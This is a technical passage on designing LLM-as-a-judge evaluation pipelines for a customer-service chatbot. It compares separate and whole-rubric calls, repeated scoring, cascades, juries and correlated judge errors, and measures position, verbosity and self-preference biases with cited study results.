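Separate calls can be faster than one long call if they run at the same time. At 100 output tokens per second, a whole-rubric judge needs 15 seconds to write ten verdicts of 150 tokens, while each separate call needs 1.5 seconds. But the pipeline has to wait for the slowest call. If each call has an independent 5% chance of a long delay, 40% of conversations will have at least one. Gates add delay because each has to finish before the next module starts. Waiting time matters little when the shop grades conversations overnight, but a great deal when a judge must approve a reply before the customer sees it.

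Some calls also fail. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, nine of DeepSeek's 5,003 separate requests failed, which lost nine verdicts. Only five of its 1,021 whole-rubric requests failed, but those failures lost 24 verdicts.

*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US retailer Lowe's handles such failures at scale. Its pipeline grades about 50,000 chatbot records a day. At the example prices, judging 50,000 conversations would cost $625 a day with the whole rubric in one call, $2,425 with separate calls, and $805 with separate calls and caching. Lowe's runs open-weight models, so it pays for computing instead of tokens.

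The pipeline divides the records into four groups that it can process in parallel, and saves its progress so it can resume after a crash. A program checks every result for missing fields, malformed answers and scores outside the allowed range. It sends only the faulty records back to the judge, for up to three retries, and matches each new result to its record by a permanent number. Retrying only the failures would be especially useful if each module had its own call. If 1% of verdicts were malformed, nearly 10% of conversations with ten modules would be incomplete, but the shop would only have to repeat the failed calls.

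Lowe's versions its prompts, output formats and settings, just as Meta versions its aggregation graph. It also records which judge model and configuration produced each result.

Kumar M and colleagues compared five judge models on sorting records by the customer's intent and the product involved. F1 was 0.82 for a model with 4 billion parameters, 0.93 for one with 70 billion and 0.91 for one with 120 billion. They recommend small models for routine monitoring and large ones for risky or uncertain cases, but publish no speed or cost figures for the comparison. They also don't report how well the scores for helpfulness or truthfulness agree with human scores. They grade individual turns, so the results provide little evidence about judging long conversations.

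Separate prompts can be easier to maintain because they need less retesting. Editing one criterion in a whole-rubric prompt may change the verdicts on the others, so the developer has to retest all of them. With separate prompts, the developer only has to retest the edited module, unless other modules depend on it. Veys and colleagues ran into such a dependency. Their judge rejected "manage ICT project" at the second question for a sentence about project management in general, although the third question was supposed to cover that mismatch, so they had to adjust the boundary between the two prompts.

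### Repeating the question instead

The money spent on separate calls could instead pay for asking the same judge several times. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this for Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, each with one request and four responses. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10 and got credit only if the best response alone had the highest score.

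| Judge | Method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | One score, with a criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Eight scores, with a criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Eight scores, with a criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Eight scores, with a criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

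The criterion was one sentence suited to the type of request. For mathematics, the judge had to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. Including the criterion added 3.0 points at almost no cost, with the largest gain in mathematics. The benchmark's labels determined which sentence to use, whereas a shop would need a router to choose the sentence or a fixed criterion for all requests.

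Eight repetitions added 9.8 points, and three gave about two thirds of that gain. Smaller models gained more, which let Claude Haiku 4.5 reach the highest accuracy at only 1.3 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score.

Some of the gain from repetition comes from breaking ties. With one score per response, 20.4% of examples ended in a tie; with eight, 4.5% did. In the extreme case where every tie was between the best response and one other, breaking ties by coin toss would have raised the single-score result to about 82% and the eight-score result to about 84%, leaving a gain of only 2 points. A judge that passes or fails one reply at a time has no ties to break, so repetition may improve it by less than the headline figure.

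The setup also favoured repetition because Lail and Markham turned off the models' reasoning and used a setting that makes answers more random. The examples averaged only about 576 tokens, so the study doesn't show how well repetition works on long agent conversations.

Eight scores cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once per batch. On those terms, the kettle shop could get five whole-rubric answers for 4.25 cents, less than the 4.85 cents for ten separate calls without caching. If it had to pay for the input each time, it could get three for under 4.85 cents. With caching, however, the ten separate calls cost 1.61 cents, less than two whole-rubric answers.

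Repeating a call helps only with random mistakes, so a developer could first repeat a sample of calls to see how often the verdicts change. Some pipelines use both separate calls and repetition. For example, *InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests AI companions for caregivers, uses a separate prompt for each quality and runs each prompt three to five times, at an estimated cost of 3 to 10 cents per conversation.

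### Spending repetitions where they help

Some conversations need more repetitions than others. A judge may give one reply a 5 every time and another anything from 2 to 5. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose a rule for dividing a fixed number of queries between such cases. If the judge's scores for item $i$ have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the average of $n_i$ scores has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. The next query always goes to the item for which this is largest. With $B$ queries in total, item $i$ ends up with about

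$$n_i = B\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

For example, suppose the shop can make ten queries to score two replies, and the variance of a single score is 0.1 for the first reply and 0.9 for the second. If it asks five times about each, the averages have variances of 0.02 and 0.18. If it asks once about the first and nine times about the second, both averages have a variance of 0.1. The uneven split makes the less certain score more reliable but the more precise one less so.

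The largest error on any item is then, with high probability, at most about $\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2/B}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving that bound takes four times as many queries.

In practice, the developer doesn't know the variances, so they first collect the same number of scores for every item and then apply the rule with deliberately high variance estimates. Otherwise, an item whose first few scores happened to agree could get too few additional scores.

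Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 assistant responses in a simulation that drew from 30 stored scores for each response. They report that adaptive allocation needed about half as many queries as equal allocation to reach the same worst error. But in their published figures for two judges and four qualities, 50,000 adaptively allocated queries matched or beat 100,000 equally allocated ones in only four of eight cases.

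These 50 to 100 queries per response are also far more than most developers would pay for. The initial phase alone used about 20, so a developer who planned to ask three or eight times would never reach the adaptive part. A simpler rule that stops once the estimate is precise enough might suit that developer better. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) used such a rule to remove 57% to 97% of the planned trials from evaluations with 200 items and ten repetitions, without changing the overall conclusions.

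A more precise score can still be wrong. Lail and Markham found that variation in a judge's scores only weakly predicted wrong verdicts, at 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) describes a method that adds another judge only if that judge reduces the error on a human-labelled sample by a set amount, either overall or for a particular kind of case. On LLMBar, a test of whether judges recognise which response follows the instructions, the method used an average of 3.5 calls and reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for the full panel of seven judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, it stopped after one judge, which was 62.6% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the full panel.

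## Cheaper and specialised judges, and the errors they share

The last premise in the argument for splitting is that cheaper judges can answer the narrower questions. If a model that costs almost nothing could judge most of the kettle shop's criteria, the extra calls would add little expense.

A "specialised judge" can be a prompt, a judge model or a decision model. Microsoft's four specialised judges are prompts, and one general-purpose model can run all of them, so this kind of specialisation saves no money by itself. A judge model is a language model with further training on examples of grading. It still writes its answer, often with reasons. A decision model takes a question, a list of permitted answers and the material to judge, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text.

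### Models trained to judge

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, compared five trained models with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model about the same size as most of them. One of the five, Prometheus 2, is a judge model designed for custom criteria, and the other four are safety filters. The tasks included spotting answers that could cause harm, reveal personal information or damage a brand.

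All five did worse than Qwen2.5 on average. The two ShieldGemma filters did little better than guessing, and Prometheus 2 beat Qwen2.5 only on personal information. Granite 3 Guardian beat Qwen2.5 in four of the six categories within its own field. The test put Prometheus 2 at a disadvantage by requiring yes/no verdicts, a format it was not trained on. It also had only 534 items, all labelled by one person and none from a multi-turn conversation. But a criterion like "promised a refund that the policy rules out" is also custom, and none of these models is likely to have seen it in training.

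Evidence from other tests is mixed. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that judge models, including some with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models on four benchmarks, although the paper's own compact judge outranked them all. In *FairJudge* (2026), a trained judge agreed with human labels on the PandaLM test set better than general models of comparable size did. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that training made a small model's verdicts much more consistent, but this doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

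Training probably helps most with the kinds of question it covered. The accuracy of small general models also varies with the kind of question. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best small models judged answers to mathematics problems with 92% to 97% accuracy, but reached only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The kettle shop can't infer from a benchmark score or a model's size how well a cheap judge will apply its returns policy.

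### Decision models on dialogue

Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against the three inexpensive LLM judges from their cost comparison. All five judged the same 5,003 cases from that comparison's nine datasets, or panels, four of which contain dialogue.

The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. The kettle shop's conversation and ten criteria come to about 5,000 tokens, which would cost 0.02 cents, a sixtieth as much as the whole-rubric call in the earlier example.

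Each decision model has 27 comparisons, against three LLM judges on nine panels. Differences in accuracy are counted here only if they were significant. When the LLM judges took one criterion at a time, Jev was less accurate in four comparisons and more accurate in four, while the Decider was less accurate in five and more accurate in eight. When the LLM judges read whole rubrics, Jev was less accurate in three and the Decider in six, so the judging mode did not change the main conclusion. However, 11 of Jev's comparisons were inconclusive in either mode, and three of the eight in which the Decider was more accurate came from a benchmark whose labels were in its training data.

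The dialogue panels come from two older datasets. FED contains chats with two chatbots and with people, rated either turn by turn or as whole dialogues. USR contains single replies to conversations from Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. The table shows the percentage of each judge's verdicts that matched the human label on criteria with three levels. A decision model's verdict can be either the level it gives the highest probability or the expected level, rounded.

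| Judge | FED turns | FED dialogues | USR Topical-Chat | USR PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, most probable level | 56.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 | 56.4 |
| Jev, expected level | 66.7 | 51.6 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Decider, most probable level | 50.1 | 41.1 | 60.6 | 57.8 |
| Decider, expected level | 48.0 | 37.8 | 69.4 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.7 | 46.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.6 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 60.6 |
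| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.5 | 46.9 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| One human rater against the others | 63.8 | 64.9 | 61.7 | 72.6 |

Suppose Jev gives "no" a probability of 45%, "somewhat" 20% and "yes" 35%. The most probable level is "no", but if the levels are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the expected level is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, which rounds to "somewhat". Using the rounded expected level instead of the most probable level raised Jev's accuracy on the FED turns by 10.5 points, more than replacing Jev with any of the three LLM judges would have. The same change made the Decider less accurate on three of the four panels, so a developer would need human labels to choose between the two methods.

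The Decider looks weaker on dialogue than it does overall. All five of its significant losses to LLM judges that assessed one criterion at a time were on the FED panels. The dialogue samples are small and contain no long conversations (the median FED dialogue is 123 words) or anything like a returns policy.

These results support asking narrow questions more than they support asking each question in a separate call. Both decision models received all the criteria for a text in one request, and Rao and Callison-Burch did not test whether the criteria interfered with one another. A decision model also gives no reasons, so the shop would learn that a reply failed the policy check but not which promise caused the failure.

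### Where a cascade can gain

A cascade runs a cheap judge on every conversation and keeps its verdict if the judge's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise, a more expensive judge, the fallback, decides.

It is tempting to expect such a pair to be more accurate than either judge alone. But on every escalated conversation, the cascade returns the fallback's own verdict, so it can't be more or less accurate there than the fallback. Any difference comes from the conversations that the cheap judge keeps. Let $A$ be the number of kept conversations on which only the cheap judge is right, $B$ the number on which only the fallback would have been right, and $N$ the total. Then

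$$\text{accuracy of cascade} - \text{accuracy of fallback} = \frac{A - B}{N}.$$

Rao and Callison-Burch used the verdicts they had already collected to calculate what cascades would have scored. The next table shows the most accurate cascade from Jev to an LLM judge on the dialogue panels and on HealthBench's medical conversations. Gemini is the fallback in each case.

| Panel | Verdicts Jev kept | Only Jev right | Only Gemini right | Gain over Gemini | Gain over best single judge |
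|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 270 of 406 | 18 | 10 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| FED turns | 306 of 600 | 10 | 8 | +0.3 | −5.2 |
| FED dialogues | 1 of 233 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| USR Topical-Chat | 147 of 360 | 2 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| USR PersonaChat | 214 of 299 | 10 | 6 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

Among the 136 escalated HealthBench verdicts, Gemini corrected 32 of Jev's mistakes and got 15 wrong that Jev had right. These changes make the cascade better than Jev but don't contribute to its gain over Gemini, which is (18 − 10) / 406, or 2.0 points. On the FED turns, the cascade did worse than the best single judge, Jev with the expected level.

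None of these gains is statistically significant, and the thresholds were optimised on the same verdicts used to score the cascade. With the inexpensive fallbacks, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 points across all nine panels, both decision models and several settings of the LLM judges. Fallbacks from each vendor's higher tier gained at most 1.7 points over the best single judge of either tier.

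The savings were larger. When the LLM judges assessed one criterion at a time, a cascade from Jev designed to match the best LLM judge cost less than half as much as that judge on seven of the nine panels. When they assessed the whole rubric at once, it cost less than half as much on four. On the dialogue panels, the cascade cost 31% to 78% as much as the best judge and was 0.2 to 2.1 points less accurate on verdicts not used to choose the threshold.

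### The same mistakes

Cascades gained so little because the judges tended to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with graded scales, 84 in all, and looked up the three LLM judges' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer.

Some repetition is expected, since a judge that often marks replies as dull will often agree with another judge's mistaken "dull". For each error, the researchers measured how often the LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. Independent errors at those rates would have produced 50.3% repetition. Of the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% were repeated, compared with 47.9% expected if errors were independent. Higher-tier models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's.

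An error here is a verdict that differs from the human label, and on the dialogue panels the raters often disagreed about that label. They were unanimous on only 4 of the 48 confident errors. Rater disagreement can't explain the similar result on HealthBench, where the physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors. The LLM judges repeated Jev's answer there in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected.

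Another possible cause is that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric. In Topical-Chat, some replies were supposed to use a given fact, but the dataset supplied none. The raters nearly always marked these replies as using the fact, while the LLM judges mostly marked them as not using it, which was reasonable because there was no fact to use. When rating whether a FED dialogue discussed its topics in depth, the Decider and each LLM judge matched the human label on one dialogue in 25, while a human rater matched the others' ratings 58% of the time.

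Adding more judges can't fix a mistake they all make, but human labels sometimes can. On PersonaChat, every judge scored replies as less engaging than the raters did. Raising every score by one level would have brought each judge's agreement with the raters to between 70% and 80%. The Decider's agreement had been only 12%. On Topical-Chat, where the criterion had the same wording, the same change would have lowered the Decider's agreement from 54% to 46%. The shop therefore has to fit any such correction to its own conversations and raters.

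### Escalating to a much stronger judge

The fallbacks in that study were often no better than Jev. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paired Jev with GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgement. In most of their tests, the judge had to pick the better or correct answer from a pair. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.9 in advance and tried the cascade on 1,610 new pairs. It escalated 31.5% of them to GPT-6 and scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost of using only GPT-6.

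The judges' errors overlapped much less on JudgeBench, where GPT-6 repeated only 15 of Jev's 75 errors (20%). On the dialogue panels in the other study, the LLM judges repeated 58% to 65% of Jev's errors. A strong reasoning model can solve a logic puzzle that Jev gets wrong, but it can't work out from extra reasoning how engaging a group of raters found a reply.

Li and colleagues also compared the cascade with its fallback, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch compared theirs with the best single judge, which is a stricter standard. On 4,850 benchmark items, GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 91.1%, above both GPT-6 (90.0%) and the cascade that used GPT-6 as its fallback (90.2%). With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, the cascade scored 91.2%, 0.1 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol alone, at about a third of the price. The two studies largely agree that a cascade is a way to save money.

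How much the cascade saves depends on the question. Jev came within about two points of GPT-6 when the text contained everything needed for the verdict, as in checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. In a live test on 570 pairs of mostly technical answers, Jev alone scored 76.1%, while the cascade and GPT-6 both scored 90.2%. To match GPT-6, the cascade had to escalate 74% of the pairs, and it saved only a quarter of the cost. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a first judge that is close to guessing escalates 90% to 100% of cases, and the saving disappears.

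Confident guessing is a worse problem, because the cascade then keeps the wrong verdicts. Li and colleagues asked three judges to find invented facts in general answers without a reference text. Their accuracy was 54% to 56%, but their average confidence was above 90%. The kettle shop should expect the same from a module that checks promises without access to the returns policy, whatever model it escalates to.

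### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer needs some labelled cases that both judges have graded. For each case, let $d$ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the fallback is right, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ cases, an average $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s$, Li and colleagues accept a threshold only if

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02.$$

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, and the rule accepts a threshold only if this estimate shows a loss of at most two points. Suppose that, out of 100 verdicts, the cascade gets two wrong that the fallback got right and corrects none of the fallback's errors. The average loss is two points but the pessimistic estimate is 4.3, so the threshold fails and the developer tries a stricter one. Even one such error out of 100 would make the threshold fail. In simulations, a rule based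 only on the average chose thresholds that lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of trials, compared with about 5% for the pessimistic rule with 96 labels.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) starts with a weak, cheap judge and moves to stronger ones whenever the current judge is not confident enough. It uses human-labelled examples to set each judge's confidence threshold, with a formal guarantee that, with high probability, the accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the developer has chosen. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

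This guarantee is compatible with the small gains Rao and Callison-Burch found, because their cascades had to decide every case. If the kettle shop required 90% agreement, the system might decide 700 of 1,000 conversations and leave 300 for staff. It could reach 90% agreement on those 700 without being more accurate than its best judge over all 1,000. The guarantee holds only if new conversations resemble the labelled ones, so the shop would have to recalibrate after a major change to its agent.

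### Juries and debating panels

If the three judges in a jury are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the shop has paid for three judges that are no more accurate than one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate logically. Together they carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. On one dataset the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, and on another the best member won. If every pair of judges' errors has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth

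$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges worth 2.2 votes implies a correlation of about 0.39, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The dialogue panels show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the middle verdict of their three LLM judges with the verdict of the most accurate single judge. The jury was level on Topical-Chat and 0.2 to 3.1 points behind on the other three. No jury did significantly better than the best judge in any of their tests, on any panel. Jev and the three LLM judges were all wrong on only 17% to 31% of the dialogue verdicts, so at least one judge was usually right, but voting couldn't identify which one.

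Juries can still be useful. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024), which Rao and Callison-Burch cite, found that panels of smaller models from different vendors can reduce bias. A jury also protects developers who have no labels to show them which judge is best and could easily pick a weak one. On the FED dialogues, the jury scored about 57%, below Gemini at 60% but well above Luna and DeepSeek at 50% to 52%.

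The results for debating panels look better. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) reviews several of these systems. One is ChatEval, whose agents have different personas. It raised correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% over a single prompt on open questions and Topical-Chat replies. In CourtEval, one agent proposes a score, a second attacks it, a third defends the reply, and the first then revises the score. CourtEval also beat earlier methods on Topical-Chat.

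These tests are less demanding than the jury comparisons. They show that debate can improve on a single prompt or an earlier method, but not that it beats the best judge a developer could have chosen. They also measure correlation, which stays the same if every score is one level too low. That shared error would ruin the exact agreement that Rao and Callison-Burch measure. ChatEval's benefit shrank when all the agents had the same persona. One persona might look at facts and another at style, so part of the gain may come from asking different questions, which modules can do without a debate.

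Having a model review its own verdict seems a poor substitute for a panel. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their own earlier verdicts and explanations and told them to correct any mistakes. Accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt, and it fell most for the two smallest models.

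## Position, verbosity and self-preference bias

Some errors that judges share push comparisons in a particular direction. A judge with position bias favours a reply because of its place in the prompt. A judge with verbosity bias favours a longer reply even if the extra words add nothing. A judge with self-preference bias favours text that it, or a related model, wrote. Averaging over many conversations doesn't remove these biases, so they can make the worse of two agents look better.

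To isolate a bias, a developer changes one feature of the comparison and keeps the rest the same. The developer tests for position bias by swapping the two replies, for verbosity bias by adding or removing words without changing the content, and for self-preference bias by changing which model writes the text or which model judges it. Swapping is the cleanest test because it leaves every word intact, whereas padding a reply usually changes its tone a little, and two models rarely write equally good replies.

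### What a swap test shows

Suppose the kettle shop compares its old and new agents on 100 customer messages. The judge reads each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and has to pick a winner each time.

| Result of the two calls | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New agent wins both times | 50 |
| Old agent wins both times | 20 |
| First reply wins both times | 24 |
| Second reply wins both times | 6 |

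The judge is consistent on 70 pairs, and its choice on the other 30 depends on the order. If the shop had always put the new agent's reply first, the new agent would have won 50 + 24 = 74% of comparisons. Always putting it second would have given 56%. Averaging both orders gives 65%, and neither agent gains from its position.

Averaging counts each of the 30 inconsistent pairs as half a win for each agent, which pulls the result towards 50%. It leaves verbosity and self-preference bias in place, because swapping the order of two replies doesn't change their length or which model wrote them. The shop also has to pay for twice as many calls.

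The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice changes when the replies swap places, here 30%. Another common measure is the difference between one half and the share of verdicts won by the reply shown first. In this example, the reply shown first wins 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, so the difference is 0.09. A developer needs both figures, because the difference would have been 0 if the 30 inconsistent pairs had split evenly between first and second, even though the order would still have decided all 30.

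### Position bias in recent judges

Norman and colleagues report that studies from 2024 and 2025 found flip rates of 25% to 50%. In their own tests in spring 2026, 16 judges had a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Across 21 judges on MT-Bench, the second measure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.045.

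Repeating a call in the same order does not reveal or correct position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had two of the strongest position biases, but their test-retest reliability was 0.99 (1 is perfect).

A judge can do well on one task and badly on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. On news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdicts on 908 pairs conflicted when the order was swapped. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one.

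Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the direction of position bias can depend on the prompt's layout. Four models summarised 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian* at nearly equal lengths, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. The flip rate ranged from 24% to 53%. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary was first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever was second on 1%. When the article came last, those figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judges favoured the summary next to the article. The kettle shop might see the same effect if its prompt put the returns policy directly before one of the replies.

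A likely reason for flips is that the judge can't tell which text is better. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes position bias as strongest when the candidates are close in quality. Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs with flips were only very slightly more alike in wording than the other pairs. This is weak evidence against this explanation, because two summaries can use similar words and still differ in quality.

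### Comparing two texts criterion by criterion

A judge that compares two replies on several criteria may face more close calls. Zarei and colleagues compared one overall choice with separate choices for informativeness, factual consistency, coherence and fluency. When the judge had to pick a winner every time, disagreement between the two reply orders was higher with the four criteria than with the overall choice in seven of eight settings. The judge made all four choices in one call, so the four-criteria setup is whole-rubric judging.

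They then allowed ties and had the judge write a separate analysis of each summary before comparing them. The table shows the percentage of disagreement between the two orders when the article came last. The last column shows how often the same summary won in both orders under the final arrangement.

| Judge | One overall choice | Four criteria | Four criteria, with ties and analyses | Same winner in both orders |
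|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.9 | 82.2 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.6 | 49.9 | 27.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 23.7 | 34.1 | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.7 | 37.5 | 13.0 | 29.2 |

Using the analyses and allowing ties together reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% across the eight settings, compared with using four criteria without either change. But the judges called 51% to 67% of the comparisons a tie in both orders, so much of the improvement came from replacing order-dependent choices with ties. This is useful if the summaries are equally good, but Zarei and colleagues had no human labels to check whether they were.

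Allowing ties did not reliably help by itself. When the judge made one overall choice, allowing ties increased disagreement in six of the eight settings, often because the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other.

The figures for four criteria also cover each criterion's verdict separately. A winner based on all four might be more stable, as an average is more stable than the values in it.

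### Order effects in pointwise modules

A pointwise module reads only one reply, so the order of replies can't affect it. But its prompt still lists the possible verdicts in some order, and the judge may favour the verdict in a particular position.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open-weight judges for position bias when scoring on a five-point scale. They listed the options in ten orders, so that each score appeared in each place equally often. An unbiased judge would then choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 28% of the time and the last 17%, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each place close to 20% of the time. Because the bias differs between judges, no single fixed order would suit them all.

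Yes/no modules have the same problem. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with scales of two, three, five and nine options. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest at three or five options and strongest at two and nine.

The order of the options can change the result of a comparison even when the judge reads one response at a time. Changing the order altered which response ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over different orders also brought some judges closer to human ratings. For GPT-OSS-20B, using ten different orders instead of repeating one fixed order ten times raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.075 on stories and 0.083 on summaries. Judges with little bias gained less or nothing. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three random orders gave roughly two thirds of the benefit. The kettle shop could shuffle the options in calls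 it already repeats, at no extra cost.

The labels on the scale can also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score responses from 1 to 5, then replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. This changed between 16% and 52% of scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 changed between 20% and 46%. GPT-4o was among the more consistent judges, and most of its changes were probably by a single point. With Roman numerals on one dataset, 16.5% of its scores changed, and the average change over all responses was 0.19 points, or about 1.15 points per changed score.

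A changed score may be just as accurate as the original, since there is no particular reason to think the original labels were right. But the shop should use the same labels for every agent it compares, and recheck its pass rate if it changes them.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call removes one order effect, the shift in scores that Xu and colleagues found when they reordered the criteria in a shared prompt.

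### When a longer reply is a better reply

A longer version of reply B, which offers the kettle customer a replacement, might add when the new kettle will arrive and what to do with the faulty one. Another longer version might apologise three times and thank her twice for her patience. A judge that scores both above reply B is probably right about the first and biased about the second. Counting how often longer replies win doesn't separate these two cases.

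LLM judges preferred longer answers in a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, and people rated longer summaries more highly in a 2020 study. Zarei and colleagues, who cite both studies, found that the longer summary won 74% of comparisons between first drafts. After they had the models revise the drafts until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer summary won only 57%.

That drop is too large to attribute to verbosity bias alone. One of the four models, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote first drafts with a median length of only 23% of the target, so they must have left out much of the article. The revisions changed content as well as length, because the feedback invited models with short drafts to add important details.

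Other recent measurements are much lower. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), five judges ranked responses from five models, and the longer response won 53.7% of the roughly 149,000 resulting comparisons. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. They warn that this result comes from a single rubric and doesn't prove that the bias has disappeared. A low correlation could also hide a bias if the longer answers happened to be slightly worse. A test that lengthens answers without changing their content would be more informative.

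### Correcting a score for length

In length-controlled scoring, the developer estimates how much length affects the judge's choices and then predicts the result for replies of equal length. The best-known version is the length-controlled form of AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. In simplified form, let $P$ be the probability that the judge prefers the new agent's reply, and $\Delta$ the number of extra words in that reply, in hundreds. The developer fits

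$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\Delta$$

to many comparisons. Here, $b$ is the effect of length and $a$ is the new agent's advantage at equal length. Suppose $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 0.4, and the new agent's reply is 100 words longer. The judge then prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. Setting $\Delta$ to 0 gives a length-controlled figure of $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52%.

This correction treats the whole effect of length as bias. If the new agent's replies are longer because they explain the warranty, the correction removes part of a real improvement. A low length-controlled score therefore doesn't prove that the longer replies contain padding, but it is a reason to read some of them.

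### Why a checklist may still reward length

eBay's experience is one reason to expect modules to help. According to Singh and colleagues, its old single-score judge was prone to verbosity bias. This is a report from practice, not the result of an experiment, and they give no measurement of the bias before or after the change.

A judge that answers a narrow question is less likely to favor a reply for seeming thorough. If a module checks only whether the agent offered a replacement, the reply's length is irrelevant. But a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist. If the kettle shop's checklist covers refunds, the warranty, delivery times and returns, an agent can pass every item by pasting in the whole policy. Each verdict would be unbiased, but the reply would get a high total score even though the customer has to search it for her answer. The shop could add a criterion for irrelevant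 material. STARe does something similar for small talk, where an overlong response counts as a sign of failure.

Modules that look for mistakes can instead penalize longer replies. Suppose a module wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, with independent errors, and fails any reply that contains a rejected claim. It would fail about 10% of sound replies with five claims and 26% of those with fifteen. Whether a modular judge rewards or penalizes length may therefore depend on how many of its criteria require content and how many look for errors.

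### Self-preference or a shared blind spot

A strong model that often picks its own answers may be right to do so. To detect self-preference, a developer has to compare the judge's choices with an independent standard of quality. Even then, self-preference is hard to isolate, because a model often can't judge answers well on questions it gets wrong itself.

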